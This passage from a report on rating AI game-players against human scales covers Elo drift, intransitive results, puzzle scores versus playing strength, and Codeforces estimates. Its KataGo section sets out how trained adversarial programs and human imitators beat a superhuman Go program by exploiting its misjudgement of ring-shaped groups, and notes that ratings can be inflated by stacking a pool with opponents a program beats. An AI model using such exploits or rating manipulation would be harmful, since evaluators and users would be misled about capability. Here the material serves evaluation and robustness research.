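Regan, Macieja and Haworth measure the quality of a player's moves, wherever the moves come from. This is their reply to the objection that modern players memorise computer-checked openings, and that Karpov would have played 50 to 100 points better with the same databases. Their reply seems right for a scale of performance, but it doesn't settle how much of the improvement is talent.

The method needs many games. At the Linares tournament of 1994, Karpov's intrinsic rating was 2917 and Garry Kasparov's was 2481, and neither is a believable measure of lasting strength. The method also depends on what counts as good play. Jean-Marc Alliot, a computer scientist in Toulouse, used Stockfish to evaluate more than two million positions from world champions' games, and his predictions of their results against each other were more accurate than Elo's. In *How Should Chess Players Be Rated?*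 (Koppe 2017), Alliot raises the problem of comparing a player who is usually excellent but sometimes blunders with one who is never quite the best but avoids disasters. He adds that players who are winning often choose the simplest move over the strongest.

Move quality has also provided a check on the 2024 correction. Kenneth Regan, who wrote the Buffalo notes, believes that the share of moves matching the engine's first choice should rise in a straight line with rating. It did not do so before the correction. It did for July to December 2024, but the average scaled error still curved below 1800. In the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), Regan used data from January 2025 and judged that FIDE's scale had recovered sufficiently, though data from later months could change that judgment.

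Engines can also be given intrinsic ratings, within limits. In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) rated leading engines at 2985 in 2007–08 and 3083 in 2013, each with a margin of 20 to 30 points. When they excluded moves after turn 60, the ratings became 3056 and 3096, which reduced the apparent progress from 98 points to 40. Engines are hard to rate this way partly because the model describes human error. People make larger errors when they are ahead, while engines' errors hardly increase.

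Intrinsic ratings also have a ceiling, because the engine that judges the moves has to be better than the player. The Buffalo notes put the limit at about 3100, beyond which the measurements are mostly noise. Major engines agree on the best move only about 75% of the time at the search depths used. The 2011 formula would give even an error-free player only 3571, below Stockfish's CCRL rating of 3792. Intrinsic ratings therefore can't show whether the scale for top engines has drifted. Weaker programs are within range, but someone would first have to show that the formula, which was fitted to human games, suits the mistakes these programs make.

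### Separating drift from progress

In a trend line, drift adds to progress or hides it:

observed rating = skill + scale offset

If an AI system's rating rises by 300 points a year on a scale that deflates by 50 points a year, its skill is improving by the equivalent of 350 points a year. Suppose the system is rated 2000 now, and a forecaster wants to know when it will play as well as today's 2800 players. Extrapolating the observed trend gives 32 months, while correcting for deflation gives about 27. At 27 months the system will be rated only about 2686, and its rating will reach 2800 about five months later.

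Rating drift does not affect an estimate of when the system will overtake the best human if both are rated in the same pool. With deflation of 50 points a year, the system's rating rises by 300 a year while the rating of a champion of constant skill falls by 50, so the gap closes by 350, which is the system's actual improvement. Drift does distort the estimate if the system is rated against engines with fixed assigned ratings, because those ratings do not change as the human scale moves. One way to measure the drift is to enter an unchanged program in the human pool every year. A lasting change in its rating would indicate drift, unless people had learned its weaknesses.

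Gradual drift is usually too small to matter beside recent AI progress. If vladchess's one point a month were all drift, it would change a two-year forecast for a system gaining 300 points a year by about four weeks. Reported Codeforces ratings rose from 1578 for o1-mini to 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think in under two years. The two ratings come from different protocols, but even a drift of 50 points a year would be only about a twentieth of that pace. The same drift would matter a great deal for a system gaining 30 points a year, or for a comparison across decades.

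Sudden revisions are more dangerous, and they can also occur in capability indexes that their makers refit as new models arrive. Suppose a program had a human-pool rating of 1500 in January 2024 and 1800 in January 2025. FIDE's formula converts the first rating to 1700 on the new scale, so the program gained 100 points and at that pace would reach 2400 in six more years. Comparing the ratings without converting the first would suggest a gain of 300 points and put 2400 only two years away.

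## When AI systems win and lose differently from people

Even in one pool with no drift, a single number per player works only if strength is transitive. If A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C by a wider margin. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time and C beats A 75% of the time. Elo ratings settle where each player's predicted total score equals the actual total. Each of these players scores 75% against one opponent and 25% against the other, which averages 50%, so all three end up with the same rating. The formula then predicts 50% for every pairing, an error of 25 percentage points that more games would not reduce.

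The ratings also depend on how many players of each kind are in the pool. If a second player identical to B joins, A usually beats two opponents and loses to one. A's rating settles 88 points above C's, which gives A a 62% chance of beating C under the formula, even though C wins three out of four games against A. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) warn in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that developers can inflate a program's rating, on purpose or by accident, by adding copies of an opponent it beats.

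### The transitive part and the cyclic part

Balduzzi and colleagues first convert each score into a lead. In Elo points, a score of p is a lead of 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)), so 75% is a lead of 191 points. They then split the leads into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Ratings can describe only the first.

Suppose A scores 85% against B, B scores 85% against C, and A and C are evenly matched. A score of 85% corresponds to a lead of about 300 rating points. A player's rating in the transitive part is the average of its leads over everyone in the pool, counting its lead over itself as zero. A's rating is therefore (0 + 300 + 0)/3 = 100, B's is 0 and C's is −100.

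| Pairing | Observed lead | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| B over C | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| C over A | 0 | −200 | 200 |

Differences between ratings always add up to zero around the triangle from A to B to C and back to A, so the transitive leads do too. The observed leads add up to 600, all of which comes from the cyclic part. Elo ratings can reproduce every result only if the observed leads add up to zero around every such triangle. In the 75% example, the observed leads add up to 573, and every transitive lead is zero.

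To capture cycles, Balduzzi and colleagues give each player two more numbers, a and b, alongside the rating r:

lead of i over j = r_i − r_j + (a_i b_j − b_i a_j)

The term in brackets changes sign when the players swap places, as a lead should. If each of three players has a and b values that are the coordinates of a point, and the points are evenly spaced around a circle, each player has the same advantage over the next, as in the 75% example.

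They tried this on published results for eight Go programs. Three of the programs form a cycle: two versions of AlphaGo, one with a network that evaluates positions (the value version) and one with a network that proposes moves (the policy version), and the program Zen.

| Pairing | Actual score | Elo | Elo with cyclic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
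| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The longer formula's better fit is less impressive than it looks, because it uses three numbers for each of eight programs to match only 28 pairings. In *On the Limitations of Elo*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) ran a harder test, hiding a fifth of the results in a range of games and predicting them from the rest. A related model with two numbers per player predicted better than Elo on average, but extra numbers made the predictions worse in games whose results were pure noise.

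Bertrand and colleagues also show that Elo can fail without any cycle. Suppose player 1 beats players 2 and 3 55% of the time each, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. The order is clearly 1, 2, 3, but player 2 has the highest total score, and Elo rates player 2 about 77 points above player 1. Their model avoids this by giving each player a strength and a consistency, which is how reliably the player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. A program that plays very well most of the time and very badly now and then would have high strength and low consistency, and a single rating can't represent both.

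Most real games mix transitive and cyclic parts, according to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023). Chess between strong players seems to be mostly transitive. Bertrand and colleagues used 4.7 million Lichess games in which one player was rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200. When they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, the order they got from their model was fully transitive. StarCraft II, a strategy video game, still looked less transitive than chess when they required 200 meetings. Pairs who meet that often are an unusual sample. The chess result suggests that one number is a decent summary for strong players on the site, but it isn't evidence that one number can place a very different kind of player among them.

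Slow rating updates and noise can look like a failure of transitivity. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues simulated votes between language models, with no cycles, and found that Elo sometimes reversed the true order of two nearly equal models. The ratings came out in the right order when the team raised K, which controls the size of each update, from 1 to 16 and averaged over 100 orderings of the same votes. A leaderboard's owner should therefore rule out slow updates and noise before concluding that there is a cycle.

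### Rare failures and steady errors

A weak human player makes small and large mistakes throughout the game. Some AI systems play far better than that for most of a game, then fail in a way that few people would. Such a system and a weak human can have the same average score but very different results against particular opponents.

An extreme case is a language model that plays perfect chess except that 1% of its moves are illegal, and an illegal move loses the game. Over 40 moves, it has a 33% chance of making at least one illegal move, so it would score 67% against both beginners and grandmasters. That score corresponds to a rating about 122 points above its opponents', so the model would be rated about 1122 in a pool of 1000-rated players and 2622 in a pool of 2500-rated players. Neither rating would predict its results in the other pool.

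Real models have failed much more often than 1% of the time. *ChessArena* includes Qwen3-8B-Chess, a small language model tuned for chess. When the prompt listed the legal moves, 0.2% of its moves were illegal and it ranked fifth. Without the list, 30.7% were illegal and it ranked 28th. In one mode without the list, OpenAI's o3 made only 1.6% illegal moves, but the testing software could not read the format of 51.1% of its answers. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), format errors alone ranged from 0.07% of answers for GPT-4o to 14.4% for Claude Opus. For GPT-5, they fell from 0.67% to 0.07% when the model reasoned for longer. Junkin and Nathanson recount that an earlier chess model based on GPT-2 lost every game against Stockfish's lowest level because it repeatedly made illegal moves. A rating for any of these models partly reflects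 whether the organisers responded to bad output by allowing another try, substituting a random move or declaring the game lost.

Other differences favour the machine. Programs don't tire in the fifth hour or get nervous in a decisive game. They can also react and carry out commands faster than any hand can move, which matters in video games. On the other hand, a program that doesn't learn between games can fall for the same trick a hundred times, while a person would probably catch on after one or two losses. Some programs also fail to finish won games, which may have contributed to the DeepMind chess network's lower rating against bots. (Exams have a counterpart to all this in questions that are easy for people and hard for AI systems.)

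### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

KataGo is a free Go program that plays far better than the best humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is already well beyond human strength. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

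The attacker is bad at Go and loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges whether certain large, ring-shaped groups of stones are safe. KataGo often estimated its own winning chances at over 99% until just before it lost such a group.

The attacker's 97.3% score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of 623 Elo points. Amateurs beat the attacker, so combining the two results would put KataGo more than 600 points below amateurs. But KataGo would easily beat them in a normal game, so no single rating for KataGo fits all three results.

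People can exploit the weakness too. One of the paper's authors, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and used the same idea without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and he also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. A professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone. Other players later beat several other top programs in the same way.

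KataGo's ordinary rating was calculated correctly. The program had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. A rating averages over the opponents a player has met, and none of KataGo's had been looking for this weakness. The rating would have predicted the next ordinary game very well, but it could not show how KataGo would do against someone with a reason to search for its weak points, which safety assessors often need to know.

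Wang and colleagues present their result as a challenge to an earlier argument that games such as Go become more transitive as players improve. That seems a little too strong, because the cycle depends on an attacker near the bottom of the scale. Skilled players who have not trained to exploit one another might still have a transitive ranking. But anyone can add such an attacker to a pool, so this is only limited reassurance about the ratings.

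Later defences have helped only partly. KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from positions like those the original attacker had exploited, and that attacker stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against the improved versions. One won 56% of its games against KataGo's May 2024 network, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another exploited an unrelated weakness to win 91% of its games against the December 2023 network, which searched 512 positions per move.

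Tseng and colleagues also tried two defences of their own. In the first, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final version beat all the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games at 512 positions per move. In the second, they used a different type of neural network in case the old design was causing the weakness, but the new program had the same weakness.

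The attacks became harder, winning 56% of games against a deeper search, down from 97%. But none of the three defences stopped new attackers. Most of these attackers found another version of the same trick, which human players easily learn to avoid.

### AlphaStar's "grandmaster" label

In StarCraft II, players build bases and command armies in real time. DeepMind's program AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's European servers in the summer of 2019. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that it reached Grandmaster, the top league, and ranked above 99.8% of active players. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* puts it in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players, or roughly the best 135. AlphaStar earned its rank in normal ranked matches against people, which is better evidence than most AI ratings have, but there is dispute about how closely its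 playing conditions matched those of human players.

In December 2018 an earlier version of AlphaStar beat two StarCraft II professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. MaNa played his usual race but TLO did not, which matters because professionals tend to specialise in one race, as DeepMind (2019) noted when it announced the matches. DeepMind reports that AlphaStar later earned its league place with all three races, using a separate neural network for each, although critics have said that it used only one. On DeepMind's account, AlphaStar is three specialists, each of which can fairly be compared with a human specialist.

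Speed is harder to judge. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, analysed the December matches. In one game AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute to MaNa's 270, and its five-second peak was 495 to MaNa's 615. But MaNa reached his peaks early in the game by switching between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar reached its peaks in battle, with every command precise. Korzekwa checked 15 other games between professionals and doubted that any player had exceeded 400 to 450 useful actions per minute in combat. AlphaStar averaged over 500 for at least five seconds on six occasions. He concluded that its speed gave it enough of an advantage to affect the match substantially.

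For the ladder games, DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 actions per five seconds, or 264 per minute, with a professional's approval. DeepMind counts selecting a unit, choosing an ability and picking a target as one action, but the game's own counter may count three. By the game's count, the limit could therefore be as high as 792 per minute. Readers would have to check the replays, which DeepMind published, to see whether AlphaStar ever came near that rate in battle.

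In the discussion of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, a former semi-professional StarCraft player who had ranked as a grandmaster thought the whole argument misguided. The player wrote that skill at StarCraft consists of working out the right actions very fast, so a program that does it faster is simply better at the game. This is a fair defence of AlphaStar's ranking, since the ladder also rewards speed in people, but it gives little support for treating the ranking as a measure of strategy, which is how many readers understood the word "grandmaster".

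In the ten December 2018 games, AlphaStar could see everything visible to its side at once, while human players see one part of the map at a time and spend actions moving the view. A version with a human-like camera lost a live game to MaNa in January 2019. Korzekwa suspected that the camera and a shorter training time were mainly to blame, though MaNa also found a flaw in how AlphaStar handled its units. That single loss can't show how much the full view had helped in the earlier games. The version that played on the ladder used a camera throughout.

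A program that trains only against itself may go in cycles, learning to beat its current style but forgetting how to beat an older one. To guard against this, DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league that included programs designed only to expose its weaknesses. This approach addresses the problem KataGo had, but MaNa said he could still spot some weaknesses in the final version. AlphaStar played anonymously on the ladder, so opponents had little chance to study it and exploit its weaknesses.

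### Engines trained to play like people

Some researchers have instead built engines that make human mistakes. The most thoroughly tested is Allie, a chess engine that Zhang, Jacob and colleagues described in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024; later published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025). They trained a 355-million-parameter network on 91 million blitz games from Lichess to predict the next move, how long the player would think and who would win. Allie also learned when to resign. It resigned in 86% of the positions where people did, and almost never where they played on.

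Allie receives both players' ratings as an input. The network has one learned signal for a 500-rated player and another for a 3000-rated player. It mixes them in proportion for ratings in between, so a rating of 2000 is 40% the 500 signal and 60% the 3000 signal. The strongest configuration searches ahead, and it searches longer in positions where it predicts a person would stop to think.

Zhang and colleagues tested several configurations of the chess engine Allie and a Maia-based rival on Lichess, in 7,483 games against 2,412 people. They grouped the opponents into 200-point rating bands and compared each engine's performance rating in a band with the average rating of the people in it. Against players rated 1000 to 2600, the two ratings differed by 49 points on average and 95 at most for Allie with adaptive search, and by 146 on average for the Maia-based rival. A 49-point gap means an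 expected score of about 57% for the stronger side.

This result is remarkable, but it does not show that Allie has a valid human rating. Allie adjusted its level to each opponent, so the 49 points measure how well it can match a human rating supplied as an input. Testing whether one number describes Allie would require fixing it at one level, such as 2000, and checking whether its scores against players rated from 1600 to 2400 follow the formula. One configuration was fixed at a 2500 level and always chose its most probable move. It performed at 2260 against 2500-rated players and 1799 against 1100-rated players. The second figure is not very informative, because FIDE's method counts even a perfect score as a lead of only 800 points, which made 1900 the maximum.

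The usual measure of human likeness, how often a system picks the same move as a human, is also a weak guide to strength. Allie's first choice matched the human move 55.7% of the time without search and 55.9% with adaptive search. Against 2500-rated opponents, though, adaptive search raised its performance rating from 2136 to 2528. Two engines can therefore match human moves about equally often and still differ by nearly 400 points against strong players, because a few bad moves can decide a game but barely affect an average over hundreds of thousands of positions.

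Newer engines match human moves slightly more often. *Otter* (2026) reports match rates of 54.7% to 57.1% for players at different levels, two to three percentage points above Maia-2, although the Maia-2 figures come from the Maia-2 paper rather than a rerun on the same positions. Maia-3, another successor introduced in *Chessformer* (2026), is the most accurate predictor of human moves so far, according to *Matilda* (2026). No engine could get close to 100%, because two people with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) therefore criticises the measure for rewarding prediction of the single most likely move and ignoring the natural variety of human play.

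Playing in a human style probably makes the engine's human rating more trustworthy. If the engine makes mistakes where people do, its results should depend less on which people it plays. The rating would still apply only to blitz games against volunteers who knew they were playing a bot. Several of them complained that it blundered late in the game and paused for a long time over forced moves.

For most AI systems, retraining to make human mistakes does not solve this problem. Developers want the strongest play they can get, and the retrained version is a different system with a different rating. Human-like engines are more useful as opponents. A new system that plays unlike people can be tested against versions set to 1200, 1600, 2000 and 2400. If its scores do not fit one rating, the evaluator can publish the score against each version instead.

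## Why solving rated puzzles does not equal playing strength

Rating a language model from full games is expensive. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, often paid more than $15 a game for one leading model and stopped at 32 games per model. Chess puzzles are much cheaper. A puzzle is a position with one clearly best continuation, usually a tactic (a short forcing sequence that wins material or gives checkmate), and software can check the answer against a stored solution. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, paid about one cent per position for the strongest of their nine models. Developers therefore often report puzzle scores, sometimes with the puzzles' difficulty ratings, and readers can easily mistake these for measures of playing strength.

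### How a puzzle gets its rating

A puzzle rating is a difficulty number that comes from the record of who solved the puzzle and who failed. On Lichess, every attempt counts as a game between the solver and the puzzle, as Lichess' *New Puzzles are here!* explains. Someone who finds the solution wins and takes points from the puzzle, and someone who makes a wrong move loses points to it. (In item response theory the puzzle would be an item and its rating a difficulty.)

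Lichess rates puzzles with Glicko-2, as it does players, so the size of each rating change depends on the gap between the player's and the puzzle's ratings and on how uncertain those ratings are. New puzzles start at 1500, and Lichess' *Some Puzzling Analysis* shows that this still produced a large spike at 1500 a month after the current system launched. The ratings settle quickly because users attempt about three million puzzles a day.

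A person with a *puzzle* rating of 2800 therefore has an even chance of solving a puzzle rated 2800. The table in *About Ratings*, from another puzzle site that uses the same idea, gives a 24% chance to a solver rated 200 points below the puzzle and 9% to one rated 400 points below. A 2400 solver who attempts eleven puzzles rated 2800 should solve about one. The hardest puzzle a system has solved is thus poor evidence of its level. Ruoss and colleagues write that their chess networks solve puzzles rated up to 2867, which is the rating of the hardest puzzle in their test set.

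Puzzle ratings and game ratings are separate scales, like the ratings of two chess clubs whose members never play each other. Neither rating is affected by results in the other activity, so nothing in the calculation makes 2000 on one scale equivalent to 2000 on the other. One could estimate the offset from people who have both ratings, but the estimate would be rough if some of them are much better at puzzles than at games.

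A very small test suggests that some players are better at puzzles than their game ratings would predict. Five people each tried 20 puzzles for *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a benchmark from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Players rated 2400 and 2035 both solved 75%, while a player rated 2265 solved 50%. In games, the 2265 player should score about 79% against the 2035 player. With only 20 puzzles each, chance could easily explain the reversal, but these results still would not support a precise conversion from puzzle scores to playing ratings.

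Lesort and colleagues point out that Lichess puzzle ratings measure difficulty for human solvers and do not estimate a language model's playing rating. The models in their study did solve higher-rated puzzles less often, so the ratings partly reflect difficulty for machines too. But every puzzle in their set rated above 2000 takes three to five moves, while every puzzle below 2000 takes one or two, so some of the extra difficulty may come from the extra moves.

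### What a puzzle leaves out

People solving a puzzle know that there is a strong move to find, but during a game nobody tells them when to look for one, such as a sacrifice. Even a small hint can make a puzzle easier. Lichess awards fewer points when people choose puzzles by theme, because the answer is easier to find if they already know that it is, for example, a fork.

Puzzle positions are also rare in games. Epoch AI generated its puzzles from games between programs of varying strength. It kept positions where the program had missed the single best move, and removed those where that move was an obvious capture. This left about one position for every five games, or one in 400 if each side made 40 moves per game. A player who searched just as hard for a brilliant move in the other 399 would waste a lot of time and sometimes play an unsound sacrifice.

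Most moves in a game are quieter than puzzle solutions. They improve a piece, prevent a plan or prepare an exchange, and several may be about equally good. Puzzle collections have to leave these positions out because there is no single answer to check. They also cover defence poorly. Lichess has puzzles in which the solver must find the only path to an even position, but it shows them only to people who ask for them.

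Solving puzzles also differs from playing a game in how players use their time. Four of Epoch AI's five human players reported their times, which averaged from 2 to almost 7 minutes per puzzle. At the slowest player's pace, forty moves would take about four and a half hours. A player in a game has to decide which moves deserve that much thought, while someone given a puzzle already knows that the position does.

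### One error among forty moves

A puzzle usually takes a few correct moves, while a game may take forty. If a player errs with probability p on each move, and errors are independent, the chance of getting through n moves without one is

(1 − p)^n

| Error rate per move | Three-move puzzle solved | Forty moves without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 67% |
| 3% | 91% | 30% |
| 11% | 70% | 1% |

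The first two players are only six percentage points apart on puzzles, but one plays a whole game cleanly more than twice as often as the other.

Errors cluster in harder games, so more games are error-free than if errors were independent. If a player never errs in half of all games and errs on 2% of moves in the other half, the average error rate is still 1%, but 72% of games are error-free, rather than the 67% expected if the error rate were 1% in every game.

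An error also affects the result only if the opponent exploits it. A beginner may not notice that a piece can be taken, while a strong engine will take it almost every time. Chess masters who reviewed games by DeepMind's 270-million-parameter network found that most of its losses to other programs each came from a single tactical blunder. In one of these games, it captured a pawn with its bishop and lost the bishop to a simple pawn advance. A network can solve more than 95% of puzzles and still make such blunders often enough to lose.

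### Equal puzzle scores, unequal ratings

In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues directly compared puzzle solving with playing strength. They tested the same programs on 10,000 Lichess puzzles and in a private tournament in which each pair played 400 games. The programs included several versions of Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing itself. One version uses only the policy network, which proposes a move directly, and another uses only the value network, which judges the position after each legal move.

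| Program | Searches ahead | Puzzles solved | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind network, 9 million parameters | No | 88.9% | 2025 |
| Leela, policy network | No | 88.6% | 2292 |
| DeepMind network, 270 million parameters | No | 95.4% | 2299 |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 95.6% | 2470 |
| Leela, value network | No | 95.9% | 2418 |

Leela's policy network and the small DeepMind network are practically tied on puzzles, yet the 267-point gap between their ratings means that Leela's should score 82% against DeepMind's. AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught engine, should score 73% against the large DeepMind network, although their puzzle scores differ by only 0.2 percentage points. The margins of error on these ratings are under 20 points, so noise can't explain either rating gap. Conversely, Leela's policy network and the large DeepMind network have almost the same rating, but Leela's fails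 two and a half times as many puzzles.

Some of this may be due to differences in the programs' inputs. The DeepMind networks receive only the current position, while Leela and AlphaZero also receive the earlier moves. Earlier moves rarely matter in a puzzle, but in a game they help a player avoid a draw by repetition, which occurs when the same position comes up three times. DeepMind's team made its networks treat any move that would immediately complete a repetition as a draw, but the networks still could not account for repetitions several moves ahead.

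The full results support this explanation to some extent. Six of the programs are versions of Leela or AlphaZero, and all six receive the earlier moves. Among them, a higher puzzle score goes with a higher rating, except for the close pair at the bottom of the table above. The three DeepMind networks are rated roughly 170 to 280 points lower than the Leela and AlphaZero results would suggest for their puzzle scores. But the DeepMind networks also learned from Stockfish's evaluations rather than from self-play, so the table can't show how much of the shortfall comes from the missing moves. Ruoss and colleagues warn that some conclusions hold only within their own family of networks.

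The scoring method counted a puzzle as solved only if every move matched the stored solution, so a network that found the difficult first move but got the third wrong received no credit. Scoring only the first move could have changed the gaps between programs.

Puzzle scores barely differ among the strongest programs. Leela with search solved 99.6% of the puzzles and had a tournament rating of 2858. Two versions of Stockfish solved 99.8% and 100%, and their tournament ratings were 2711 and 2935, respectively.

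Leela had already shown a more extreme mismatch in its first months. In ChessBase's *Leela Chess Zero* (2018), Albert Silver describes giving 100 easy tactical positions to Leela and to Firefly, a weak engine rated 2250. Firefly solved 94 and Leela solved 41. Silver expected Leela to "get trounced" in a match against Firefly, but he stopped the match when Leela was leading 10–0. Leela then beat an engine rated 2494 by 15½–4½. This was one person's informal test, but a 10–0 score is unlikely to be luck. Silver thought Leela's positional play made up for its weak tactics.

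The choice of puzzles can also make a strong player look weak. *Diversifying AI* (2023) describes 68 puzzles that DeepMind researchers collected because the positions trick modern engines. Some show fortresses, positions in which the side that is behind can hold out indefinitely. AlphaZero struggled with these puzzles despite being far stronger than any human. Its score on them is a poor guide to its results in ordinary games, where such positions seldom arise.

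### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Bhaskar and colleagues found the same problem in current language models. They built QUEEN, a small language model connected to one of Leela's networks, and compared it with three general-purpose models. In the puzzle test, each model wrote out the whole expected line, including the opponent's replies. A line failed if any move in it lowered the expected win rate by at least ten percentage points compared with Stockfish's choice. The researchers also tested the models on single moves in 1,000 ordinary positions from human games.

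| Model | Puzzle lines without a mistake | Ordinary moves that are not mistakes | Game rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 68.8% | 97.1% | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.9% | 89.0% | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.1% | 86.8% | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.6% | 73.6% | 1822 |

QUEEN is only two percentage points ahead of Gemini on puzzles but 496 points ahead in rating, which corresponds to an expected score of about 95%. Their mistake rates on ordinary moves explain the rating gap better. At those rates, QUEEN would make about 1.2 mistakes in a 40-move game and Gemini about 4.4. If the mistakes were independent, QUEEN would play 31% of such games without a mistake and Gemini 1%.

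With 32 games per model, the standard errors are about 80 to 115 points. QUEEN's lead over Gemini is too large to be noise, but Gemini's 130-point lead over Sol could be. The ratings may also overstate QUEEN's strength somewhat, because part of its training data came from its own games against weakened versions of Stockfish, and four of the eight opponents in the rating games were weakened versions of Stockfish. This seems unlikely to account for 496 points, though.

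The comparison also depends on how the puzzles are scored. If only the first move of each puzzle counts, QUEEN leads Gemini by nine percentage points instead of two. But first-move scores don't reliably match playing strength either. An early version of QUEEN avoided a mistake on the first move in 73.9% of puzzles, against 53.5% for Luna, but had a lower rating, 1782 to Luna's 1822. C1-4B, a small model trained specifically for chess, scored 43.2% on the puzzles and lost all 32 of its games.

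Older models show a similar pattern in *ChessArena*, which used about 1,000 Lichess puzzles. These models also lost games through illegal moves and unreadable answers.

| Player | Puzzles solved | Game rating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 55.6% | 1948 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 1819 |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess | 10.5% | 1776 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.1% | 1483 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.2% | 1686 |
| Random legal moves | 0.7% | 1524 |

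Gemini 2.5 Pro solved a quarter as many puzzles as o3, but its rating was only 129 points lower, which is within the margin of error. Qwen3-235B solved 13 times as many puzzles as the random player but had a slightly lower rating. This can happen because the random player always makes legal moves, while a model can lose from a winning position by making an illegal one. The chess-trained Qwen model solved barely more puzzles than the much larger Qwen3-235B but was rated 293 points higher.

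Scores from different puzzle sets are even harder to compare. Lesort and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 55.4% of their puzzles, almost exactly o3's score in *ChessArena*. But they selected puzzles by number of moves and across ratings from 400 to 2800, so the similar scores do not show that the two models are equally good at puzzles, let alone at chess.

### When puzzles are a fair proxy

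Puzzle scores track playing strength well among closely related systems. DeepMind's three main networks, with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters, solved 88.9%, 94.5% and 95.4% of the puzzles and had tournament ratings of 2025, 2259 and 2299. A straight line through the results for the two smaller networks predicts a rating of 2297 for the largest, two points below its actual rating. Each rating has a margin of error of at least 15 points, so some of that accuracy is luck. The same line predicts 2012 for Leela's policy network, which is 280 points too low.

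A smaller experiment by Ruoss and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained networks of the same size on the same million games to predict either the value of each move, the value of each position, or Stockfish's preferred move. These networks solved 83.3%, 77.5% and 65.7% of a smaller puzzle set, respectively. In games against each other, the networks finished in the same order, with gaps of 235 and 257 rating points. QUEEN's puzzle results and rating also rose between its first version and its last.

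Using puzzle scores to compare the playing strength of related systems makes sense if the systems have a similar balance of skills. When the same kind of network gets more data or more parameters, its tactics and its quiet moves tend to improve together, so measuring one gives a decent idea of the other. A different training method can change that balance, as can training on puzzles, which might raise the puzzle score without helping much in the rest of the game.

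A developer can reasonably use puzzles to compare successive versions of one model, provided the input, prompt, scoring and puzzle set stay the same and the scores are not close to 100%. It would still be wise to play some full games every few versions to check that higher puzzle scores still go with stronger play. Lesort and colleagues use a shorter check of this kind. After their puzzle tests, they run short stretches of play to see whether prompts that improve puzzle results also improve moves in games.

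In *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), Leela Chess Zero's developers responded to DeepMind's paper by testing their own networks on 1,000 Lichess puzzles, also without search. The test is a fair comparison of puzzle solving, but it can't establish which family of networks plays better, because DeepMind's own table includes networks from the two families with equal puzzle scores but ratings 267 points apart.

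Converting a puzzle score into a human game rating requires data from people who have both kinds of rating. It also requires assuming that puzzle skill and playing strength are related in an AI system as they are in those people. Deriving a Codeforces rating from problem difficulties raises a related issue. If a capability threshold refers to playing strength, such as a game rating of 2500, the evaluator should have the system play games. A puzzle threshold is fine for a rule about tactical problem-solving, as long as the puzzle set and scoring method are specified.

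## Codeforces ratings of language models

The Codeforces ratings that developers publish for language models are usually estimates. A developer has the model attempt problems from past contests and calculates a rating from the results. *Solvita* (2026), which introduces a programming agent, calls its figure a contest-local estimate rather than an official account rating, because official ratings also depend on the site's eligibility rules and its updates after each contest.

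A language model's estimated Codeforces rating depends heavily on the rules for time, number of attempts, tools, choice of contests, order of submissions and number of runs. Codeforces sets most of these rules in live contests, while the developer sets most of them in simulated ones.

### From a place to a rating

Codeforces adapts the two-player Elo system to contests in which hundreds of people work on the same problems. Contestants' places depend on which problems they solve, how quickly, and how many wrong programs they submit first. The rating formula treats the standings as a set of two-player games, in which each contestant has beaten everyone who finished lower. For any rating a language model might have, the Elo formula gives each person's chance of finishing ahead of it. Adding up these chances gives the number of people expected to finish ahead of the model. The model's rating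 for the contest is the value that makes the expected number equal the number who actually did.

Suppose five people enter and the model finishes third, with two people ahead of it.

| Person's rating | Chance of finishing ahead of a model rated 2000 | Chance of finishing ahead of a model rated 2200 |
|---|---|---|
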